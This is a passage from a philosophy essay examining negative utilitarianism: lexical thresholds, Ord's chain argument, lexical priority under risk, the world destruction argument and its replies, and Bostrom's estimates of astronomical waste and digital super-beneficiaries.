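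A classical utilitarian rejects the fourth premise and accepts the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. If a tortured life is worth −1,000,000 and a slightly bad one −1, then ten billion tortured lives total −10^16, and more than 10^16 slightly bad lives are worse. Weak negative utilitarians with a constant k agree, because k multiplies both totals. Mogensen suggests that his argument may be a reason to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and notes that some experts on population ethics have never seen what is repugnant about it.

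Someone could try to reject both the premise and the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion by treating large populations of slightly bad lives as incomparable with the tortured ones. This would mean giving up completeness, and the other premises would still imply that adding enough tortured lives together with any number of blissful ones is not at least as good as adding nobody.

The remaining option is to reject the fifth premise and hold that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of slightly bad ones. Lexical total utilitarianism implies this. It gives each life a pair of numbers (a, b), where a measures how well the life goes in deep and important respects, such as autonomy or meaning, and b measures more trivial goods and bads. We add up the pairs and compare the totals for a first, using b only to break ties. If a superb life is (1, 0) and a slightly bad one is (0,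 −1), then one superb life and a trillion slightly bad ones total (1, −10^12), which is still better than adding no lives. If a tortured life is (−1, 0), two superb lives outweigh it.

Rejecting the fifth premise also affects how we evaluate the present world. About 20 billion chickens and perhaps 10,000 trillion ants are alive at any time. If the fifth premise is true, and such animals are conscious and have lives slightly worse than nothing, their numbers could easily make the world bad overall. Mogensen points out that an optimist who rejects the premise can claim that the best human lives outweigh any number of such animal lives.

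The fourth premise is the most open to doubt, because it already gives some suffering absolute priority. It holds that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones, which Mogensen acknowledges is a lexical claim. The proof then extends that priority to comparisons with good lives. Anyone who thinks that enough small harms add up to a great one will reject the premise, and Ord gives the best-known argument for doing so.

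### A chain from agony to a pinprick

Ord imagines a long series of levels of suffering, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. His argument has four steps:

1. A million people at one level of suffering are only finitely many times as badly off as a million people at the next level down. Multiplying these finite factors together, a million people in agony are only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks.
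2. Removing the pinpricks one at a time never makes things infinitely better, so a million people in agony are only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick.
3. Some amount of happiness, such as one happy year, outweighs a pinprick.
4. By adding happiness, we can keep increasing the value of an outcome in small steps without ever reaching a ceiling. So some amount of happiness outweighs a million people in agony.

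The result depends heavily on the size of the steps. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, each 1% worse than the one below. Agony is then about 21,000 times as bad as a pinprick, and about 21 billion happy years outweigh a million people in agony. If each step is instead twice as bad as the one below, it takes about 10^307 happy years. These factors are invented, but even 10^28 people who each live for a century would live only 10^30 years in total. Ord's argument is therefore compatible with the view that no achievable amount of happiness outweighs the agony.

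A defender of the threshold has to accept a sudden break either between two almost identical intensities of suffering, between some number of pinpricks and one more, or at a ceiling on the value of happiness. Ord finds all of these implausible but can imagine someone accepting one if they had to.

*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* describes what happens if the break is in intensity. In its example, a mugger will cause one case of extreme suffering unless we inflict slightly milder suffering on a million people. A defender of this version agrees. The mugger then demands ten more victims, and ten more after that, and the defender has to keep agreeing as long as she is sure that this prevents the extreme case. A classical utilitarian who accepts terrible suffering at least gets a great deal of happiness in return, but here there is only more suffering.

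A defender replied in a comment that calling this "more total suffering" begs the question, since the dispute is about which outcome contains more suffering. He also denied that suffering just below the threshold feels similar to suffering above it. If we start at 1 and subtract 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on, we never reach 0.2. Similarly, we might keep making extreme suffering slightly milder without ever getting below the threshold.

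The arithmetic is right, but it depends on subtractions that shrink towards zero. Ord's steps are the smallest differences a person can detect, and a finite number of them leads from agony to a pinprick. The reply therefore holds only if the scale has a gap, where the mildest possible relief from extreme suffering feels like an enormous improvement. Pain might work like that, but we would need evidence from people who have felt pain on both sides of the gap.

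If the break is in the total amount of suffering instead, the mugger fails, because enough milder suffering also crosses the threshold. But when the total is just below the threshold, a very small addition can cross it. In the essay's example, preventing someone from stepping on a Lego brick then matters more than giving billions of people the greatest joy imaginable. Suffering at other times and places also counts towards the total, so whether an ice cream is worth a poke with a paperclip could depend on whether someone broke a leg 10,000 years ago. This version gives up separability, so it also faces Parfit's objection about Egyptology.

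Knutsson, in his reply to Ord, suggests a ceiling on happiness. If all the happiness in the world can be worth at most 1 million units, it can never outweigh suffering worth −2 million. But if mild suffering has no ceiling, happiness can never outweigh 2 million pinpricks worth −1 each either. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, considers a similar limit on headaches, where one headache is worth −1, two are worth −1½, three are worth −1¾, and no number reaches −2. He objects that this values different people's wellbeing differently. A ceiling on happiness has the same fault, because the billionth blissful life would add less value than the first.

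Another reply is meant to make the break less abrupt. Suppose the happiness needed to outweigh suffering of intensity s is 1/(10 − s). It is 1 at intensity 9, 10 at 9.9 and 1,000 at 9.999, and at 10 no finite amount is enough. The required happiness is already enormous just below the threshold, so crossing it makes less practical difference. But the requirement still goes from finite to infinite at the threshold. And the claim that worse suffering always needs more happiness, without limit, doesn't imply that there is a threshold. A requirement of s², for example, would grow without limit but be finite at every intensity.

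### Whether welfare has to behave like a number

Another objection is that utilitarians can't consistently hold the threshold view. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* lists four claims that utilitarian theories share: we should promote value, only wellbeing has value, everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and an outcome's value is the sum of the values of the lives in it. These claims may seem to imply that enough happiness outweighs any suffering, since a large negative number plus a larger positive number is positive.

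Defenders of the threshold view answer that this also assumes that wellbeing behaves like the real numbers. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive amount, however small, will exceed any other amount. None of the four claims includes the assumption that wellbeing has this property.

We can add up wellbeing without allowing any amount of happiness to make up for one tortured life. We can write an outcome as a vector (−t, w), where t is the number of tortured lives and w is the balance of all other happiness and suffering. We add outcomes by adding each part separately, and we rank them by the first part, using the second only to break ties. A world at (0, 10) is then better than one at (−1, 10^100). This method still counts everyone equally. It differs from lexical total utilitarianism because only torture affects the first number, so even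 a superb life can't make up for a tortured one.

So the four claims don't settle the question, and someone who believes happiness can outweigh any suffering needs an argument about happiness and suffering themselves, such as Ord's chain. But this doesn't show that the threshold view is true.

Some people appeal instead to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms ranks those gambles by the expected value of some real-valued utility. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is preferred. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

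Let A be a blissful world, B a modestly good one and C a world with a tortured life. Continuity implies that some gamble between A and C, with a real chance of C, is as good as getting B for certain. A threshold negative utilitarian can deny this, and then the theorem doesn't apply to her. She can still satisfy the other three axioms by ranking gambles with vectors, so her preferences needn't be inconsistent. Smith also thinks it is far from obvious that a plausible account of value must satisfy continuity, since many people would refuse to risk a terrible outcome for a minor benefit, however small the risk. But if she denies continuity, she has to take a position on small risks, which are the hardest problem for her view.

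### When the torture is only a risk

Real choices rarely involve certain torture. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks what absolute priorities imply when an act has only some probability of violating them, and he considers three answers.

One option is to tolerate no risk at all. If an action has any chance of leading to torture, no benefit can justify it when a safer option exists. But almost every action has some chance of leading to torture. Building a school in one town rather than another might change the probability by one in a trillion, and we would then have to choose the town with the lower probability, however much more the pupils would benefit in the other. Happiness would matter only when the probabilities were exactly equal, which hardly ever happens.

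The opposite answer is to apply the priority only when torture is certain. This avoids absurd demands, but since almost nothing is certain, the priority would almost never affect a real decision.

The third answer sets a limit on acceptable risk. Suppose the limit is 5%, and two unrelated actions each have enormous benefits and a 4% chance of causing torture. Each is permissible whether or not we do the other. If we do both, the chance of at least one case of torture is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so doing both is forbidden. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that two independent right actions can't add up to a wrong one.

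A defender could apply the limit to whole series of actions. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials, assuming that punishing the innocent is absolutely wrong. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the limit, they will almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials, so the limit would forbid the whole system. A defender could instead limit the risk to each individual. But a limit of 10% would forbid an action with a 10.1% chance of torturing one person and allow picking one of ten groups of a million people at random and torturing everyone in it, because each person's risk is only 10%.

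Some philosophers have tried to build a better theory of risk for absolute priorities. Smith shows why treating torture as infinitely bad doesn't work, using the example of a doctor who must choose between three medicines. Each cures a fatal disease but may kill the patient, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If a death is infinitely bad, all three medicines have an expected value of minus infinity, so the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest. Vectors solve this problem because they let her compare the probabilities of death first. But vectors alone again imply that no risk is tolerable.

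Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) that theories with absolute priorities can still give satisfactory guidance. According to Smith, he combines vectors with the idea of a de minimis risk, which is so small that we may ignore it. The doctor can then compare serious risks of death, and we needn't choose where to build a school based on a one-in-a-trillion risk.

But small risks add up across a large population. If we ignore a one-in-ten-billion risk of torture for each of 10^28 future people, we should expect 10^18 tortured lives. This is the original case again, with a great deal of happiness and some actual torture. Some defenders of the threshold view therefore accept that no risk is small enough to ignore.

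Smith accepts that ignoring small risks could undermine the whole framework, and he proposes to define these risks by how abnormal an outcome is rather than how improbable. For example, any particular ticket in a large lottery is very unlikely to win, but nothing abnormal has to happen for it to win. He aims to show that decision theory can model absolute priorities, not that there are any. The proposal may suit a doctor or a judge, but it is less convincing for choices that affect a vast future, where events that would be abnormal in any one life are almost certain to happen to someone.

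A defender can also appeal to our ignorance. We usually have no idea which site for a school makes torture less likely. If our probabilities are too vague to rank the sites, the priority on torture doesn't favor any of them, and we can choose the one where pupils would be happiest. This makes the view easier to live by, but only while we stay ignorant. If a study found that one site lowered the probability of torture by one in a trillion, we would have to choose it regardless of everything else.

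Risk also makes Ord's chain harder to resist, because the steps can vary the probability of torture instead of the level of pain. The chain starts with a good world that has no chance of torture. Each of 1,000 steps raises the probability of one tortured life by 0.1 percentage points and greatly increases everyone's happiness. If every step is an improvement, transitivity implies that a world with certain torture and enormous happiness is better than the first world. A gap in the scale of pain doesn't block this conclusion, because the torture is the same at every step. Someone who tolerates no risk of torture rejects the first step, while someone who tolerates risk up to a limit must accept some steps and then reject one that adds the same amount of risk.

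Huemer recommends replacing absolute priority with a very large finite weight, so that a probability p of violating a reason with weight W counts for p × W. Suppose one tortured life is as bad as 10^15 blissful lives are good (another invented figure). A one-in-a-thousand risk of torture then outweighs anything less than a trillion blissful lives, while a risk of one in 10^20 counts for only a hundred-thousandth of a blissful life, too little to determine where to build a school. This is a weak negative utilitarian view with an extreme weight on the worst suffering. It is more defensible than the threshold view because it avoids the problem of risk and still matches that view on most serious risks of torture. However, it accepts the original package once there are more than 10^15 blissful lives, and people who are certain that nothing could justify the torture will still reject it.

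## A painless end to all sentient life

Suppose a ruler could end all sentient life instantly, without causing pain or fear. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart described a similar ruler who could end only human life. Smart took it as certain that the people alive at the time would otherwise suffer at least a little before they died, so ending their lives would reduce suffering and negative utilitarianism would require it. Yet he thought we would all regard the act as wicked.

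This is the most common argument against negative utilitarianism, and philosophers usually call it the world destruction argument. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) traces it to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it against his own theory, which held that some evils are too bad for any good to counterbalance. J. J. C. Smart, Ord and Tännsjö, among others, have since endorsed it.

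R. N. Smart thought that classical utilitarians could explain why the act is wicked by pointing to the happiness its victims would lose. In a footnote he added that conscious experience may be so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, a reason he found harder to fit into utilitarianism.

### When an empty future ranks first

The past is the same whatever the ruler does, so we only need to compare futures. If life ends, future happiness and suffering are both zero. If life continues, there will be some happiness H and some suffering S.

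| Value function | An empty future ranks first if |
|---|---|
| Absolute | Anyone would suffer at all |
| Lexical | Anyone would suffer at all |
| Lexical threshold | Any suffering beyond the threshold would occur, or S is greater than H |
| Weak | kS is greater than H |
| Classical | S is greater than H |

If sentient life continues, some people and animals are certain to suffer, so the empty future ranks first on the absolute and lexical views, however happy the alternative is. It also ranks above any realistic alternative on the threshold view if torture lies beyond the threshold, because torture happens now and nobody could stop all of it at once. On the weak view, the ranking depends on k, the weight given to suffering. If the alternative held 60 units of happiness and 20 of suffering (invented numbers), the empty future would rank first only if k were above 3.

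A classical utilitarian agrees with the ruler if she believes that future suffering will exceed future happiness. J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1989 that she would have to be a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who thought that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson objects that she doesn't have to be nearly that pessimistic. For example, nine beings at +1 and one at −10 have a total welfare of −1, although nearly all of them are happy.

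Much depends on the welfare of animals. Knutsson cites the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields, who rated the lifetime welfare of farm animals in the United States on a scale from −10 to 10. Both gave negative scores to pigs (−2 from Norwood and −5 from Shields) and to caged laying hens (−8 and −7), but they disagreed about chickens raised for meat, which Norwood scored 3 and Shields −8. Many wild animals have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young. Knutsson concludes that sentient beings on Earth fare terribly overall.

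He may be right, but the disagreement about chickens, which are among the most numerous farm animals, shows how much such totals depend on who does the rating. Even if suffering outweighs happiness today, a classical utilitarian might not side with the ruler, because people might come to treat animals much better, or there might be far more happy beings later. To side with him, she would have to believe that suffering will outweigh happiness over the whole of the future.

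### Whether ending life would minimise suffering

Some defenders of negative utilitarianism deny that the ruler would bring about the best outcome. In a 1963 symposium, H. B. Acton argued that reducing suffering is different from eliminating it. J. J. C. Smart answered that elimination is the best case of reduction, and compared Acton to someone who says that zero is not a number. On the absolute view, J. J. C. Smart is right, because −S is highest when S is zero.

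J. W. N. Watkins, who described himself as "a sort of negative utilitarian", made a better reply in the same symposium. He argued that life might emerge again and evolve, perhaps with more pain than if humanity had survived. To prevent that, the ruler would have to destroy the possibility of life, and Watkins liked to think no human could ever do that.

J. J. C. Smart had several answers. Some experts believe that the evolution of higher life forms depended on many lucky accidents, in which case sentient life would probably not return. If they are wrong, we can suppose that the ruler ends all life, sentient or not. Even if life did return, Earth might first be free of pain for hundreds of millions of years. And the ruler only has to minimise suffering as far as he can, so it doesn't matter that he can't help beings on the planets of distant stars.

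Whether Watkins's reply works depends on the amounts of suffering involved. Suppose continued life would contain 100 units of suffering, and life would have a one-in-five chance of returning if it ended. If the new life would contain 300 units, the expected suffering is 60 and the empty future still ranks first. If it would contain 600, the expected suffering is 120 and the empty future no longer ranks first. The long painless interval that J. J. C. Smart mentions helps his case only if it lowers the eventual total. It might, because Earth won't be habitable forever and a late start would leave less time for suffering.

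David Pearce replies that only humans or their successors could ever end the suffering of wild animals, and that they might one day look after a much larger part of the universe. Knutsson lists related considerations. If only humans died out, wild animals that suffer would have more room and nobody to help them, and another civilisation might spread through space in our place and cause more suffering than we would. But a surviving humanity could also multiply suffering beyond Earth, so it isn't clear whether human extinction would increase or reduce suffering overall.

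The point about wild animals works against R. N. Smart's original case, in which only humans die, but not against a case in which all sentient life on Earth ends. None of these replies applies if the ruler could end sentient life everywhere and permanently.

A defender may object that this last version is too unrealistic to test a moral theory. Arrhenius and Bykvist think it matters little if a principle has strange implications in cases that break the laws of nature, but that it should handle cases that are only beyond our present technology. R. N. Smart's own case is of the second kind, and he remarked that it had become less fanciful. Permanently ending sentient life throughout the universe is much closer to the first. So the replies have some force against the claim that the theory has terrible practical implications, but not against the claim that it ranks outcomes wrongly. An absolute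 negative utilitarian still has to rank an empty universe above a nearly perfect one, whether or not anyone could choose between them.

### The wish to go on living

A negative utilitarian may also hold that frustrated preferences, rather than painful feelings, are bad. Erich Kadlec pointed out in 2008 that nearly everyone likes to live and would consider being killed the greatest evil anyone could do to them. On the preference view, even a painless death is bad because it frustrates one of people's strongest preferences.

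Arrhenius and Bykvist give two answers. The first is that a preference can be frustrated only if someone has it, so if the ruler kills everyone, nobody is left whose wish to live goes unmet. Defenders of the preference view respond that we should count preferences from all of history, including those of the dead. Many of us think this way when we keep a promise to a dead friend, so the first answer is not very strong.

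Their other answer is harder to rebut. Even if we count the wish to live, the unmet preferences of future people will probably together outweigh the preferences that the ruler would frustrate. We could try to avoid this by counting only people who exist now. Arrhenius and Bykvist admit that this makes an absurd result harder to derive, but then suppose that everyone alive has a long and very satisfactory life ahead with many small frustrations.

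Suppose each person's wish to go on living counts for 50 units, and that if they lived, they would have one small frustration a day, worth 0.01 units, for 60 years. Those frustrations add up to about 219 units per person, so the theory ranks ending these lives above letting them continue, even though everyone would be glad to go on living. A defender could give the wish to live priority over any number of small frustrations. She could also let a life's satisfactions make up for its frustrations, but then she would no longer hold the absolute view.

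Defenders also point out, correctly, that any theory that counts something as bad, including classical utilitarianism, will favor extinction in some imaginable future. But classical utilitarianism favors extinction only when the future would contain more suffering than happiness, while this version of negative utilitarianism can favor it even when everyone's life is going well.

Knutsson and Vinding describe views on which nothing is good, but being destroyed is bad for those destroyed, or the act of destroying is bad in itself. The best outcome might then be one where suffering ends peacefully, with everyone's agreement, and nothing is destroyed. This gives a clear reason to prefer ending suffering peacefully to ending it violently. But if destruction is bad by some fixed amount, it will still be less bad than letting life continue with enough future suffering.

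### Refusing to act on the ranking

Other replies don't dispute the ranking but deny that the ruler may act on it. The simplest reply appeals to rights. Clark Wolf argued in 1996 that policy makers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living. Contestabile writes on his website, Socrethics, that philosophers who see a "totalitarian potential" in negative utilitarianism add human rights as a limit on any attempt to improve the world. He compares the resulting view to a political party within a democracy. According to *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry instead adds autonomy and respect for preferences to the theory's basic values.

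R. N. Smart considered a reply of this kind in *Negative Utilitarianism*, because Popper had also condemned tyranny. He thought the rule against tyranny rests on the fact that even benevolent tyranny leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if everyone were dead. If the rule did not depend on tyranny's effects, he thought anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously should override it.

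His point holds for rights that we respect only for their effects. But if people have a right not to be killed that doesn't depend on effects, it applies even if nobody survives. Most people believe that such rights limit what we may do to increase happiness, and it would be odd if they couldn't also limit what we may do to reduce suffering. Anyone who accepts these rights gives up utilitarianism, but can still believe that suffering matters most.

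Another reason not to act is that nearly everyone wants life to continue, and those who want to reduce suffering will achieve more by compromising with others than by threatening what others care about most. This reason is compatible with utilitarianism and strong in real life. But it seems to fail in R. N. Smart's case, because once the ruler has acted, nobody is left to cooperate with.

Knutsson describes an argument, based on ideas from Caspar Oesterheld, that might fill this gap. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason much as the ruler does but want different things. The ruler's choice is evidence about what they will do. If he overrides everyone else's values as soon as he has the power, he should think it more likely that they will override his, and some of them may be deciding about enormous amounts of suffering. His choice may shift his estimate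 only slightly, but a slight shift can matter if there are enough such agents. The argument requires a controversial decision theory, on which we should consider what our choices indicate as well as what they cause. Knutsson thinks the argument works equally well for classical and negative utilitarians.

Any real attempt would also do harm. Pearce argues that nobody could plan the extinction of all sentient life painlessly, and that even contemplating it would cause distress. Wolf similarly argues that if miserable people were killed, others would find out and become "even more miserable and fearful". *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator* raises the possibility that people suffer merely from knowing that others seriously advocate negative utilitarianism, in which case its supporters might have reason to stop. These harms count heavily against acting in the real world, but R. N. Smart's case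 excludes them because the end comes without pain or warning.

A more general defence comes from indirect utilitarianism, which R. M. Hare developed. It holds that we usually get the best results by following firm moral rules and developing good character, rather than by calculating the consequences of each act. On this view, a good negative utilitarian could never bring herself to kill everyone. Knutsson finds this defence unsatisfactory because the theory still implies that killing everyone would be right if it had the best results. The best dispositions may also differ from person to person, and a choice with enormous stakes seems like one whose consequences we should calculate.

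Indirect utilitarianism therefore fails as a defence of the theory, but it is much better practical advice than Knutsson allows. Anyone who concludes that she ought to kill everyone is far more likely to be mistaken than right, and the mistake would be irreversible. That is a good reason to have a rule against it that no calculation can override.

### Killing everyone to replace them

Knutsson argues that classical utilitarianism has the same problem, so the world destruction argument is no reason to prefer it. He doesn't claim that any of the replies above removes the problem for negative utilitarianism. Under classical utilitarianism, it doesn't matter whose happiness makes up the total. Dale Jamieson reported in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected the theory partly because it gives no grounds for objecting to painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with equally happy people.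 Knutsson notes that academic writers have barely mentioned this argument since, but still cite R. N. Smart's.

Three of the cases Knutsson discusses help compare negative and classical utilitarianism. In Paradise with Suffering, everyone is very happy but there will be some mild pain, and someone could painlessly end all life. In Suboptimal Earth, someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with new beings (biological or digital) whose total well-being would be higher. In Suboptimal Paradise, nobody suffers, but replacing everyone would slightly increase total well-being.

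The table applies four of the value functions to these cases, assuming each has only two options. The numbers are again invented, with happiness first and suffering second.

| Case | Leave everyone alive | Kill everyone | Classical | Weak, k = 3 | Lexical | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradise with Suffering | (1,000, 1) | (0, 0) | Leave | Leave | Kill | Kill |
| Suboptimal Earth | (100, 10) | (1,000, 500) | Kill | Leave | Leave | Leave |
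| Suboptimal Paradise | (1,000, 0) | (1,001, 0) | Kill | Kill | Kill | Indifferent |

In Suboptimal Earth, the classical total rises from 90 to 500, so the killing is right on the classical view. Absolute negative utilitarians, who count only suffering, must oppose it because suffering rises from 10 to 500. On the weak view, the killing is right only if k is below about 1.84. Suboptimal Paradise is a problem for every view that gives happiness any weight. It isn't much better for the absolute view, on which painlessly killing everyone, with or without replacing them, is a matter of indifference if nobody would suffer either way.

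Knutsson finds classical utilitarianism's implications worse. He argues that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill. Killing to create happier beings has no such excuse. But his examples support the ruler less than he suggests, because the vet's animal is suffering and the officer's target is an attacker, while most of the people the ruler would kill are neither in agony nor attacking anyone.

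Knutsson argues that it means little for a classical utilitarian to say her theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations unless we have a way of counting possible situations. She also can't easily object that the absolute view favors ending a paradise to prevent one pinprick, because the classical view favors replacing everyone in it for one additional unit of happiness.

The two theories are therefore parallel in what they require. Each can require killing everyone alive against their will, and under each, the people killed matter only for what they add to a total. Even Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts much of this. The Center for Reducing Suffering quotes his view that objections with counterparts against classical utilitarianism "have little force when we assess the relative merits" of the two theories. The problem also extends beyond utilitarianism. Knutsson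 imagines a theory that values beauty and courage as well, which could require someone to replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one, as long as she did so courageously.

The parallel is weaker if we compare only how the theories rank two worlds, neither of which came about through violence. Many people would accept that a paradise with slightly more happiness is slightly better than one with less, but far fewer would accept that an empty world is better than a paradise with one pinprick. Knutsson deliberately sets this comparison aside because he takes the world destruction argument to be about killing and violence. He is right that much of the argument's force comes from them, and that classical utilitarians can't use that force against their rivals. But they can still object to the absolute and lexical rankings, as Ord did with the utopia and the rose thorn.

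### What suffering-focused authors say about extinction and violence

People who hold suffering-focused views today mostly reject any attempt to bring about extinction. According to a 2015 online FAQ on negative utilitarianism, trying to increase the risk of extinction "would be very bad even by NU standards." Vinding published a book the same year subtitled *Why Negative Utilitarians Should Not Aim for Extinction*. Pearce writes that a negative utilitarian "is not compelled to argue for the apocalyptic solution", and proposes using biotechnology to phase out suffering while life continues.

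Two organisations take a similar position. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics* argues that trying to reduce suffering by violating the widely shared values of respect for life, personal autonomy and ecosystems would be "self-defeating". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* recommends uncertainty between plausible moral theories and "taking into account moral cooperation for all our decisions".

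Knutsson and Vinding describe empty space as "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful", and think that adding things to it can't make it better. They also think critics sometimes claim that a suffering-focused view would justify destroying the world when it wouldn't, as with views that include rights.

These authors reject violence for different reasons, some more secure than others. If violence is wrong because it would be self-defeating or would destroy cooperation, the case against it depends on facts that could in principle change. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed can reject violence regardless of those facts.

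## A universe filled with happy digital minds

Much of the objection to ending all sentient life concerns the killing. Choosing whether to fill empty galaxies with happy minds harms nobody, so it tests more directly whether happiness is worth creating. Suppose an aligned AGI has secured good lives for everyone on Earth. Its makers can have it settle many galaxies and run as many happy digital minds there as physics allows, or leave those galaxies empty. People alive today are equally well off either way, and we can assume that the minds would be conscious.

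On the classical view, leaving the galaxies empty is an immense loss. The absolute negative view implies that nothing is lost, because empty galaxies contain no suffering and no outcome can score higher than zero. A lexical negative utilitarian prefers to fill them only if the new minds would never suffer, even slightly. A threshold negative utilitarian can accept some ordinary suffering among the new minds, but no torture. On the weak view, whether to fill the galaxies depends on k and on how much suffering comes with the happiness.

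### Lives lost with every second of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known estimate of what is at stake on the classical view. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. According to one estimate he cites, a civilization with advanced nanotechnology could get 10^42 computer operations per second from each star. Simulating a human brain takes roughly 10^17 operations per second or less. Each star could therefore support 10^25 human minds, and the supercluster 10^38.

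If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second of delay. Bostrom also gives a figure for people who doubt that computers can run minds. If an average star could sustain 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and the loss would still be more than 10^13 lives per second. He assumes that these lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably also provide at least minimally good conditions.

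Bostrom concludes that classical utilitarians should care much more about safety than about developing technology as fast as possible, even though these numbers seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while we could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of ever using them is worth as much as 10 million years of use. Bostrom therefore thinks it would be worth delaying settlement by more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, where existential risk is the risk of an event that destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limits its potential.

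Bostrom separately considers views that prioritize people who exist now or will exist anyway. On these views, the billions of possible future people lose nothing if they are never created. But people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settling space, so speed matters too and has to be weighed against safety.

MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, also argues in *Better Futures* (2025) that a future without any catastrophe could still fall far short of what is possible. On the classical view, a civilization that survives for a billion years but never leaves Earth would lose nearly all the value in Bostrom's estimate.

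An absolute negative utilitarian can accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic but deny that anything is lost if these minds never exist. She would read his figures as estimates of how many minds could suffer. If one in 10^15 of the 10^38 digital minds were miserable, there would be 10^23 miserable minds, as many as all the biological humans the supercluster could hold. On her view, no outcome is better than one without suffering, so filling the galaxies with minds only adds risk.

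Most people who give suffering extra weight will want to compare that risk with the likely benefit. Suppose, using invented odds, that an attempt to fill the galaxies has a 99% chance of producing 10^38 units of happiness and a 1% chance of producing 10^38 units of suffering, perhaps because the AGI creates minds that suffer by mistake. The expected classical value is 0.98 × 10^38. The weak view also favors the attempt if k is below 99, or below 9 if the chance of failure is 10%. On the absolute view, the expected value at a 1% chance of failure is −10^36, and no amount of happiness in the successful case would change it.

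### Digital minds that are easier to make happy

Bostrom's estimate counts minds with experiences like ours. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider minds that get much more well-being from the same resources. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so utilitarianism seems to require giving it everything. Shulman and Bostrom find "monster" pejorative and instead use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

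They describe several ways for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries:

- Computers can copy minds quickly, and each copy may need few resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.
- A digital mind could think thousands of times faster than we do, and so fit thousands of subjective years into one calendar year.
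- Boredom and tolerance wear down human pleasures, and hunger limits how much we enjoy food. Designers could leave such limits out.
- If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, designers could create minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper confuses the possibility that one digital mind might benefit more from resources than one human does with the possibility that many digital minds might together outweigh humanity. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks that individuals have claims that we can't simply add up, but not to utilitarians, because the total rises in the same way in both cases.

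Shulman and Bostrom recognise that if super-beneficiaries already exist, then "from a simple utilitarian perspective" we ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. They don't recommend this. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

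The third policy gives humans 0.01% of resources and super-beneficiaries the rest. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary human purposes, it may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. In Bostrom's supercluster, 0.01% of the stars is a billion stars. Shulman and Bostrom therefore find it attractive to make this split more likely and both extremes less likely, partly as a hedge against being wrong about ethics.

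An absolute negative utilitarian would prefer a fourth policy that leaves most of the resources unused. If someone will use them anyway, she would choose the policy that causes the least suffering, which need not be the one that favors humans. Digital minds designed without pain might suffer less than the humans who would otherwise live on those resources. She would have the strongest reason to support another part of Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which is to reduce the potential for ultra-efficient production of misery, even if that leaves humans somewhat worse off.

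### Whether creating happiness has value in itself

Someone can care about happiness and still see no reason to fill the galaxies with happy minds. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, examines the inference that anyone who would be happy if born ought to be born. He objects that unborn people are not a special kind of people waiting to exist, so if nobody creates them, nobody misses out. Broome (2005) quotes Narveson's summary, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and thinks it is our most common intuition about the subject.

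Neutrality is different from negative utilitarianism. Unlike the absolute view, Narveson's slogan gives us a reason to make existing people happier even if they aren't suffering. But most people who accept the slogan also accept the Asymmetry, on which creating miserable people is still bad. They have no reason to want the happy digital minds and a strong reason to fear the miserable ones, so they agree with the absolute view about empty galaxies but not about people on Earth.

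In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) defends the Asymmetry by comparing well-being to promises. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Similarly, if someone is going to exist, we have reason to make sure their life goes well, but the prospect of a good life gives us no reason to create them.

Other views go further and deny that happiness has value in itself even for people who exist. Ajantaival discusses views on which no good can offset suffering in *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024). Two of them apply to digital minds in different ways:

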